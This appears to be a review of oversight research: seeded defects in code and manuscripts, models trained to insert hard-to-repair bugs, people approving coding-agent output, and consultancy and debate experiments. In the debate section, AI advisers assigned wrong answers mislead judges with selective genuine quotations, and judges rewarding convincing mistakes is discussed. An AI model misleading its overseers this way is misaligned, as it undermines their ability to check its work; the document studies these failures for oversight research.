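In the mammography experiments the advice was false, but here the critic is meant to help people find a planted bug. The catch rate therefore measures how often a person or a critic finds a planted bug, not how easily wrong help misleads people. A contractor might catch 80% of planted bugs and still believe every bug that a critic invents.

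Researchers would have to plant false critiques to measure that vulnerability. They could start with a thoroughly tested program, such as one that adds up a month's invoices, and make a second version with a bug. They would then randomly assign each reviewer to one of five conditions.

| Program | Critique | What the condition provides |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | Unaided baseline for false alarms |
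| Correct | Says that a sound line skips the last invoice | Vulnerability to an invented bug |
| Buggy | None | Unaided baseline for catching the bug |
| Buggy | Reports no problems | Vulnerability to a missed bug |
| Buggy | Describes the real bug | Benefit |

If 5% of reviewers reject the correct program without a critique and 35% reject it after reading the false complaint, their vulnerability to that complaint is 30 percentage points. Researchers should also record whether the reviewer repeats the complaint, since someone may reject the program for another reason. Critics produce many false complaints on their own, and using those instead of invented ones would show how persuasive a real critic's mistakes are. Letting only half the reviewers run the code would also be useful, because a quick test would expose many false complaints.

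An experiment with 29 developers came close to this design. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 faults into 12 small programs. Developers reviewed some programs alone and others starting from a ChatGPT review. In a third condition, they started from a review that listed every inserted fault, which the researchers had written but presented as automatic. Developers kept almost all the comments in this review, and an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised.

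Every comment the researchers wrote was correct, so keeping them was the right decision. Replacing some with false comments would have provided the missing measurement. The 89% figure is not that measurement, because many of ChatGPT's comments were true, though often minor.

The experiment gives some indication of how developers using ChatGPT fared on the bugs it missed. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the inserted faults on average, and developers who started from them ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. They therefore added roughly 8 percentage points out of a possible 58, or about one in seven of the faults ChatGPT had missed. If developers working alone would have found half of those faults, as they did of all faults, relying on ChatGPT lowered the detection rate for them by about 36 percentage points. The true reduction is probably smaller, since ChatGPT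 may have missed the harder faults.

The clearest evidence that a wrong AI judgement can mislead raters comes from research outside coding. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated whether statements were factually correct, with different kinds of AI help. When they saw the AI's judgement together with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the examples the AI had got wrong. When they saw only search results or a debate, their accuracy didn't change. When Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and didn't change significantly on those it had got wrong. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a single verdict backed by reasons, such as a critique, may be especially persuasive.

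*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer that can read a whole repository and run programs. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That figure doesn't separate changes that fixed a real bug from changes to working code made because the programmer believed a false comment.

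Trębacz and colleagues chose to have the reviewer make fewer comments, with more of them correct, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want it to comment only when the expected saving is greater than the expected cost:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

If a correct comment saves 60 minutes, every comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false one wastes another 20, then a comment is worth making when it has at least a 31% chance of being right. But a false alarm that the code's author rejects wastes a few minutes, while one they accept can put a new bug into working code. Planting false critiques would show how often authors accept them. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee of safety. The fourth condition in the table would test this.

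### Letting models insert the bugs

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models, instead of paying people, to insert the bugs. They expected this to produce faulty code closer to what an AI assistant normally writes. Several groups have since used models to insert bugs, mostly to train systems that repair code.

In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and a smaller open model to add exactly one bug to each of thousands of competition programs. The prompt listed five types of bug to choose from, such as errors in loops or conditions. This produced 8,808 altered programs in C++, Java and Python. Some of the original programs were correct, and others already contained a human mistake.

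GPT-5 wrote these bugs on purpose, so they are injected errors rather than mistakes it made while trying to write correct code. Granger and colleagues say that natural errors would be more realistic, but that they could not collect enough code of known origin. Their automatic check confirmed only that the altered programs were valid code. A change that didn't affect what the program does could pass this check, and a critic that correctly reported no bug would then seem to have missed one.

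Models simply told to write bugs tend to write easy ones. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to insert bugs and to repair them. With plain instructions, it settled on superficial one-line changes. *ATGen* (2025), a method for training models to write software tests, avoids asking directly for faulty code because deliberate bugs may differ from natural ones.

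Wei and colleagues got harder bugs by telling the model to delete sections of code or undo past changes, and by rewarding it for difficult bugs. The model received a reward of 1 − 1.8s for inserting a bug, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeeded. A bug repaired in 10% of attempts earned the model 0.82, and one repaired in half of them earned only 0.10. The model received a penalty if all attempts succeeded or none did. Like the contractors' one-in-three check, this selects bugs that a current model often fails on, which are hard but not necessarily natural.

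#### Bugs made by accident

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 either to insert a bug into existing software or to add a new feature without breaking anything. If the new feature made an existing test fail, they kept the result as a bug. These accidental bugs are natural errors, although the researchers set up the task to produce them.

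| Bugs | Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | Repaired by GPT-4o | Repaired by GPT-5 | Files changed | Length of change (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted on purpose | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% | 1.3 | 435 |
| Made by accident | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% | 4.2 | 4,376 |

Sonwane and colleagues say the accidental bugs were the hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o repaired more of them than of the deliberate ones. The range of accidental bug types was also closer to that of real bugs in open-source projects, while the deliberate bugs were mostly of two types. However, the accidental bugs were much further from real bugs in size than the deliberate ones were. In SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems, the average change is 394 tokens long and affects 1.2 files.

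The difference in size doesn't make them a bad test for AI critics. People wrote most of the bugs in those projects, while the critics discussed here check code written by AI, and an AI agent adding a feature may well change far more code at once. A bigger limitation is that the researchers kept a bug only if it made an existing test fail, and had the model keep changing the code until one did. The set therefore leaves out mistakes that the tests would miss, just as McAleese's caught bugs leave out mistakes that raters missed.

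Wei and colleagues turned a model's failed repairs into new problems, which combined a bug the model had inserted on purpose with mistakes it had made by accident. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real repairs in reverse, going from the corrected code back to the faulty code. In one version, a second model makes the change without knowing that it introduces a bug. This should make the bugs more like those of human developers, but not necessarily more like an AI's own mistakes.

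#### Are inserted bugs still easier to catch?

Mahmud compared natural and inserted errors in the same 42 chip designs. A language model had made the natural errors while writing the code. A program had made each inserted error by changing a single operator, for example by swapping one comparison for another. The 12 models that reviewed the designs missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). Each set of 504 judgements covers only 42 bugs, so a few unusual bugs could account for much of the difference, but ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than inserted ones.

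This seems to contradict McAleese's finding that inserted bugs were harder to catch. The results probably differ because the teams chose their bugs differently. McAleese's contractors tried to get their inserted bugs past a critic, while the natural bugs were ones a rater had already noticed. Mahmud's inserted bugs came from a mechanical rule, and the natural ones were found through simulations, so no reviewer had to notice them first. Inserted bugs can therefore be harder or easier to catch than natural ones, so a critic's score on them is a poor guide to how many natural errors it will miss.

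The same gap appears outside code when a model inserts the errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers on contradictions inserted by a language model, and every reviewer did worse on real mistakes. Having a model write the errors doesn't by itself make them realistic. Provoking accidental errors, as Sonwane and colleagues did, seems more promising, but their evidence concerns how varied the bugs are and how hard they are to repair. It doesn't show whether critics or people overlook these bugs as often as they overlook natural errors in ordinary use.

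Researchers could compare accidental and inserted bugs by having one model write many solutions to the same problem and keeping those that contain accidental bugs. The model would then insert bugs of the same types into its correct solutions. Critics and people would review both sets without knowing which bugs were inserted. Researchers would need to find the accidental bugs with much more thorough tests than programmers normally use, because otherwise the comparison would again leave out the bugs that are easiest to miss.

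## Seeded defects in work that people approve or rate

A programmer who uses a coding agent may do little besides approve its work. The agent edits the file, some automatic checks pass, and the programmer decides whether to hand the result on. To measure how many errors this approval catches, researchers can deliberately add errors, called seeded defects, to the finished work and count how many get through.

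In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. Participants had to use a coding agent that changed the file directly. They could read and edit its code, run their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

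In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the checks. In the remaining two, it had a blatant defect, failed the checks, and came with a comment that exposed the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw the results for their three solutions, and then did one of each kind again.

### A bill that ignores refunds

In one task, the code had to calculate what each club member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds, and ignoring cancelled charges. The silent defect made the code ignore refunds as well.

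Suppose the club charges a member $40 and then refunds the $40. The total should be zero, but the faulty code gives $40. Rerunning the example from the task description might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handles cancelled charges correctly. To find the fault, a participant had to test a charge together with a refund, or read the code closely enough to see that it never subtracts anything. They then had to recognise that $40 was wrong, correct the code and check the correction.

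Nine of the 12 people who got this defect resolved it. The other five silent defects were harder.

| What the code does | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals each member's bill | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Builds a queue from waiting-list requests | Keeps a person's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
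| Reports the status of machines | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Lists who attended each class | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merges overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The overall rate of 39% (28 of 71) therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It would have been 57% with only the three easiest defects and 22% with only the three hardest.

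### Plenty of checking, mostly of the wrong thing

Participants rarely just accepted the agent's code. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, they did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs to see where each attempt failed.

| What happened in the 43 tasks where the defect survived | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
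| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from general checks. These people were already checking, so advice to check more would probably do little for them. They needed to know which requirements the passing checks didn't test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could point out those requirements.

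Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They saw their results before the second round, and many learned that their work was faulty. One said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, but there is no comparison group that practised without seeing results. The first round is probably closer to ordinary work, where a programmer may not learn for months that an approved change was wrong.

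People were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they were better at spotting the defect in the results. In the first round, 15 participants produced output that exposed the defect, and 11 of them recognised it. In the second, 20 did so and 19 recognised it. People who have just been fooled are more likely to question an odd total that they might have explained away when they expected the code to be right.

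### Confidence did not reveal the misses

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 missed defects, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who resolved the defect were only slightly more confident than those who missed it (4.30 vs. 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 vs. 3.94 in the second).

This is expected on any single task, because someone who has fixed the refund bug and someone who never noticed it both hand over code they believe is correct. Average confidence also barely changed after participants learned how they had done. It went from 4.17 to 4.09 on the next silent-defect task, even though 26 of the 36 had handed over code with a silent defect in the first round.

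Confidence would therefore be a poor way to choose which approvals to recheck. A company that rechecked only the solutions rated below 4 would have looked at nine of the 43 failures.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they resolved. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have led them to rate their checking as more thorough.

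Resolved tasks also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for missed ones. The 10.8 minutes include the time people spent repairing the defect and testing the repair, so we can't conclude from this difference that five more minutes of checking would catch many more defects.

An experiment without repairs gives some idea of how much time checking alone adds. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, 27% longer than the 97 seconds taken by those who accepted it. The increase in the coding experiment was 86%. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but repairs probably explain a good part of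 the extra five minutes in the coding experiment.

The programmers who judged assertions also rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Explanations written by a language model didn't improve their accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, the programmers were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99) but no more accurate.

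### After a failure that everyone could see

Dissanayake and colleagues expected blatant defects to make people more careful on later tasks. In interviews before the experiment, one AI user recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The team calls this suggestive evidence that a visible failure briefly makes people vigilant.

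The evidence is very thin. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. Two more successes in the smaller group would have raised its rate from 9% to 27%. The p-value of 0.046 is just below the usual threshold. The difference remained after the team adjusted for how hard each task was, but that adjustment doesn't rule out the possibility that these six people happened to be poor at finding defects.

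The numbers also don't fit well with the explanation that the effect of a failure wears off after one correct task. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the blatant one in a round, so the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. A correct task after a failure might make people more trusting than they were at first, but that is a separate claim that would need a much larger experiment to test. Without one, this result is too weak a basis for scheduling warnings.

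### What participants would have written themselves

Nobody in the coding experiment wrote the programs without the agent, so the experiment can't show how many of these defects participants would have produced on their own.

The defect that merges back-to-back classes comes from a single comparison. The code checks whether the next class starts before or exactly when the current one ends, but it should check only for an earlier start. Programmers also make this kind of mistake without help, so the effect of the agent's mistake depends on how many people would have avoided it when coding alone. With the agent's faulty code, one of 12 people met this requirement (8%). The agent's mistake would have lowered accuracy by 25 points if four of the 12 would have succeeded alone (33%), and by 92 points if all 12 would have.

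A group that codes without the agent would settle this, but the researchers would have to score more than the seeded defect. People who write the whole function themselves may handle back-to-back classes correctly but make other mistakes that the agent avoided. They would also take longer, and some of the beginners might not finish.

Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, compared with 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. The beginners' low rate also doesn't mean that the agent harmed them most, because people who struggle to find a defect in the agent's code may also be the most likely to write a worse program without the agent.

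### Summaries written to mislead

OpenAI researchers had earlier used seeded flaws to test whether AI critiques help people judge text. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a forerunner of the work on code critics, they paid labelers to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and then to write a second version with a flaw meant to be hard to detect.

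Other labelers then listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight model-written critiques, which they could copy or edit. The passages were at most a few thousand words long, and labelers were instructed to read only as much as necessary.

Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 4 to 32 points. Unlike the coding experiment, this one compares people with and without help, but the help is of a different kind. It measures how much a critic helps when the work is bad, not how much harm a wrong critic does.

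Saunders and colleagues also worried that labelers might be accepting false critiques, so they asked the writer of each misleading summary whether the faults that others reported were real. The writers judged almost the same share valid whether labelers had the model's critiques (71%) or not (73%).

That is reassuring about the typical complaint, but labelers with help also made more complaints. They reported 0.96 valid faults per summary, compared with 0.62 without help. If 71% of all complaints were valid with help and 73% without, invalid complaints rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, an increase of roughly 70%. A rater who lowers a summary's score for each fault would also have lowered it more often for faults that weren't there.

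All of these summaries contained a deliberate flaw, so the figures don't show how often a critic turns people against good work. The team also tested ordinary summaries. Labelers found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written ones when working alone and 78% with critiques, and the average rating they gave these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of the extra criticism was surely deserved, since the model's summaries had real faults, but nobody had established which summaries were sound.

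### Nine major errors in a manuscript

People also miss most planted errors when no AI is involved. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes how 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, handled three manuscripts, each with nine major and five minor errors. To make the manuscripts, the team took published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted the errors (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004).

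Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first manuscript, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The rise doesn't necessarily mean they improved, because the later averages come from a stronger group. Those who dropped out after the first manuscript had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

These reviewers had no machine to defer to, yet on average they reported less than a third of the major errors in the first two manuscripts. A low catch rate therefore doesn't by itself show automation bias. The participants in the coding experiment may have trusted the agent too much, or they may have missed about as many mistakes in its code as they would have in a colleague's.

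The count of reported errors also makes the reviewers look worse than they were, because reviewers have not always overlooked the errors they leave out. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop reading. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who took part in an experiment of this kind, described doing so in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She wrote a quick paragraph rejecting the paper, and the researchers never asked her for a fuller list.

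Reviewers did better at recommending a decision than at finding errors. Those who had no training reported an average of only 2.13 of the second manuscript's nine major errors, but 76% of them recommended rejecting it, which the researchers considered the right decision. The other 24% are more worrying, because they recommended something short of rejection.

The reviewers knew that the manuscripts were part of a study. Some searched for the topic, found the original article and assumed the paper must be good. Others realised someone had tampered with it and looked harder for errors. The first reaction lowers the catch rate and the second raises it, and there is no way to tell which was stronger.

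### Why a catch rate needs clean work beside it

A catch rate on seeded defects measures how often particular people found particular faults under the conditions of the experiment. A low rate can be enough to refute a strong claim. For example, a catch rate of one in 12 is strong evidence against a company's claim that human approval will stop a scheduling bug like the one in the coding experiment. But a high catch rate is not enough to show that people are good overseers, because someone who rejects everything catches every defect.

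Researchers who seed defects must also give people clean work and count the false positives. Kaufman and colleagues did this by pairing each of 26 functions with one correct assertion and one wrong one. The team selected the mistakes from natural errors by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. For example, one function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, each listed once. The wrong assertion requires a number to appear twice in the result if it appears twice in the first list, so it raises an error when the function works properly.

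The false-positive rates below are 100% minus the share of people who accepted the correct assertion.

| Function | Rejected the wrong assertion | Rejected the correct assertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parentheses | 82.4% | 81.8% | 0.6 points |
| Checking three integers | 75.0% | 17.6% | 57.4 points |
| Finding numbers that are close together | 17.6% | 23.1% | −5.5 points |
| Finding numbers common to two lists | 10.0% | 7.7% | 2.3 points |
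| All 26 functions | 49.0% | 26.1% | 22.9 points |

Programmers had the highest catch rate on the assertions about parentheses, but they rejected the correct one almost as often as the wrong one, so they showed no sign of being able to tell them apart. They did much better at this on the integers, even though the catch rate was lower. The individual rows are rough, because each assertion got only about 14 judgements on average and the team chose these functions for their unusual results. The last row is more reliable. A programmer who rejected 49% of all assertions at random would have caught as many wrong ones as these programmers did, so only the 23-point difference between their rejection rates for wrong and correct assertions reflects an ability to tell right from wrong.

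False positives matter just as much when reviewers list faults instead of giving a verdict, because a longer list has more chances of including the planted error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting caught the most errors, 71, and made 512 comments. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest, 30, and made 125 comments. The number of comments doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 704 and caught 66 errors. Litvak didn't check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct, so these results don't show which system would waste the least of an editor's time.

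The *BMJ* trial's findings on training have the same gap. Reviewers who had received a self-taught course or a day of teaching reported more major errors in the second manuscript than untrained reviewers did (3.14 and 2.96, compared with 2.13). They were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). All three manuscripts were bad, so harsher reviewers would have got better scores even if they were no more discerning. The trained reviewers' higher error counts suggest that they learned something about finding errors. But without a sound manuscript, the trial could not show whether training also made them reject good work.

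Work without existing defects is hard to find, since published papers and ordinary summaries have faults of their own. Short programs are a better choice because researchers can test them exhaustively.

Dissanayake and colleagues already have data from 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct, but they don't report how often participants suspected it was wrong. Suspicion alone could not have raised the number of resolved defects, since participants had to repair the fault. It could still have slowed them down or led them to break working code. Comparing the correct-code tasks in the two rounds would show whether participants lost more time or broke more working code as the share of defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%.

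## AI advisers assigned to argue for the wrong answer

In a consultancy experiment, an adviser, called the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and a judge can challenge it. Only the consultant has read the text, and the researchers choose at random which answer it must defend, so it is wrong about half the time. The consultant can reply to the judge's challenges, whereas a seeded defect or a false BI-RADS category stays the same when a reviewer doubts it. Of the experiments on AI oversight, consultancy experiments come closest to the clinical ones, because the researchers decide which cases get wrong advice.

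Researchers have mostly used consultancy as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of the same judge. In a debate, an adviser who distorts the text faces an opponent who has also read it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods at New York University. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, took turns as advisers and judges. The texts were science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The researchers used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

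In each turn, the consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 of exact quotation. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask anything and decide when to stop, and gave a probability for each answer after every turn. Some consultants were GPT-4, and the rest were people standing in for future AI systems that argue well.

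### One consultation, step by step

One of the stories, *The Cool War*, follows Pashkov, a Russian spy who has to switch places with an American colonel. He sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. The consultant, in this case a person, had to argue that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

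The judge started at 50% for each answer. The consultant described the plot as a Cold War struggle and quoted a line Pashkov says to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked for the surrounding passage as a verified quotation and received it.

Later the judge asked what a dishonest adviser would quote to support the other answer. The consultant offered a weak argument, that the Cubans are eventually arrested with the weapons, and called it a tough sell. The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer, then asked for the beginning and end of the story, neither of which concerned the sale, and for evidence of Pashkov's real intentions. The consultant repeated the line about disturbances. After eleven messages from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence but suspected that the consultant might be hiding something.

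The consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. In the text, Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice during the sale and later leaves it in a stolen car so that the Cubans get the blame. The consultant quoted the passage where he takes the invoice but left out what he does with it. In a debate on the same question, the opposing adviser quoted the passage about the car, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

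Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts to show the contrast, so the examples illustrate how a consultant can mislead a judge but not how often this happens. The consultant misled the judge mostly with genuine quotations and needed few outright lies. The judge asked sensible questions, but a judge can't easily request a passage without knowing that it exists.

### How often the judges were wrong

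In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with the same kind of stories, using only language models as advisers. They hired 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The team also used language models as judges, and measured how well both kinds of judge did with no adviser.

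| Judge | Adviser | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The first team didn't run a condition without an adviser. The 50% is an estimate based on the judges' starting probabilities, which were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The advantage of debate was statistically significant with human advisers (p = 0.04) but not with GPT-4, which debated poorly, often repeating quotations and rarely answering its opponent's points.

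The consultancy figures average over right and wrong consultants, so a judge who always believes the consultant would score 50%, the same as a judge who guesses at random. The language model's 54% could therefore come from near-total trust or from near-random guessing.

To tell these apart, researchers need the judge's accuracy with right consultants (R) and with wrong ones (W) separately. The judge agrees with a right consultant at rate R and with a wrong one at rate 1 − W, so if half the consultants are right:

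agreement = (R + 1 − W) / 2

In a balanced consultancy experiment, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time. If R is the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right and W is the judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong, then R − W = 2 × agreement − 1, where agreement is how often the judge sides with the consultant. The accuracy gap therefore depends only on how often the judge agrees. A judge who agrees 80% of the time has a gap of 60 points, whether or not the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. The average of R and W reflects that ability, and rises above 50% only if the judge believes right consultants more often than wrong ones.

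Michael and colleagues report that human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. For GPT-4 consultants, they report judges' accuracy both when the consultant argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one. Because they assigned answers at random, the gap between these two accuracies should reflect only how much wrong advice misleads judges and how much right advice helps them.

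| Consultant | Accuracy with right consultant | Accuracy with wrong consultant | Vulnerability | Benefit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | About 88% | 60% | −10 points | 38 points | 28 points |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | −37 points | 24 points | −13 points |

The 88% follows from the overall 74% if equally many consultants had each answer. Vulnerability and benefit use the estimated 50% baseline.

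Vulnerability is negative in both rows, meaning judges did better with a consultant arguing for the wrong answer than they would have by guessing. The consultant still has to reveal parts of the story, and a judge who notices that its case is strained can pick the other answer. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that its judges were right more often when it was assigned the wrong answer than when it was assigned the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie is strong evidence that the consultant's answer is wrong, whereas a judge with an honest consultant may never be sure that no lie is coming.

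The published text of the second experiment doesn't report human judges' accuracy separately for consultants who argued for the right answer and those who argued for the wrong one. Overall, judges were right 78% of the time, with the two cases weighted equally. Even if they were always right when the consultant argued for the right answer, they must have been right at least 56% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Against the 60% baseline, their vulnerability was at most 4 points, though the true loss could be somewhat larger because the team measured that baseline on other questions.

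Wrong consultants barely lowered accuracy below guessing, but they made judges sure of wrong answers. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges of human consultants were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by giving both answers 50% at the start. The penalty for extra rounds lowered their average by at most about 0.2. Judges who were always 74% confident in their answer would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty, so the rest of the gap came from misplaced confidence.

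Both teams also read the transcripts to see why judges chose wrongly. In the first experiment, 52% of the mistakes with human consultants involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the second, the figure was 74%, and only 14% of mistakes involved a judge who went along with a wrong consultant without seeing plausible evidence. The teams labelled the causes by hand, and one mistake could have several, but few of these errors look like automation bias.

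### Letting the adviser choose

In ordinary use, an AI adviser argues for the answer it reached itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own side. Its wrong answers are natural errors, or close to them, whereas those in assigned consultancy are injected.

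All the judges in this experiment were language models, mostly weaker than the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In some tasks, the judge couldn't see an article the consultant had read. In others, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, both had the same information but the consultant was more capable.

When advisers argued for assigned answers, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. However, Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. When judges could see everything the advisers saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

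In open consultancy, the judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. If a consultant is right on 80% of questions and the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, the judge is right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). This is worse than the 80% it would get by accepting everything, because it rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate.

This also matters for training, because a model rewarded whenever such a judge accepts its answer gets as much reward for a convincing mistake as for a correct answer. In open debate, where one adviser chooses a side and another opposes it, judges accepted slightly fewer right choices but rejected many more wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the rewards that a weaker judge gives after a debate, after a consultancy and after seeing only the answer, and reports that debate helped.

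Part of debate's advantage may come from the judge hearing both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested "double consultancy", in which the judge gets separate arguments for both answers but the advisers don't respond to each other. This was the strongest baseline in the paper. Comparing debate only with ordinary consultancy can't separate the value of a second argument from the value of rebuttal.

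### Judges with opinions of their own

Later experiments moved from questions about fiction, such as why a spy sold ammunition, to questions on which judges already had beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among mainstream judges who started and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did (20.0% compared with 9.9%).

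In this design, a judge who starts with a correct belief can be talked out of it, much as a radiologist can give up a correct reading. Researchers can therefore count harmful reversals instead of comparing judges with random guessing. They found fewer such reversals with debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also started from what judges believed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). According to the abstract, the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0, that rise is not evidence of a benefit.

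### What the radiologist can see

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. A doctor reading an AI's suggestion is also in this position, with some important differences.

The judge knows that the consultant argues for a wrong answer about half the time, so the consultant's support for an answer is no evidence that it is right. Judges have good reason to be suspicious from the start and no reason to defer, whereas some deference was sensible in Bernstein's chest X-ray study because most of the invented results were right. Judges may therefore resist a consultant's wrong advice much better than they would resist wrong advice from an adviser who is nearly always right.

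Unlike a radiologist who sees only a word from the AI in the corner of an image, the judge can also question the adviser. Asking their own questions seems to help judges less than one might expect. Khan and colleagues had some judges question the adviser themselves and others read transcripts in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, and found no significant difference in accuracy. They didn't test human judges on consultancy without any questions, so the result shows only that people's questions were no more useful than a model's.

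The largest difference is that a radiologist who doubts a false "Normal" can look at the evidence, the X-ray, again, while a consultancy judge has to ask the consultant for another quotation. A hospital could reasonably train radiologists to form their own view first, but that training wouldn't help a judge who hasn't read the story.

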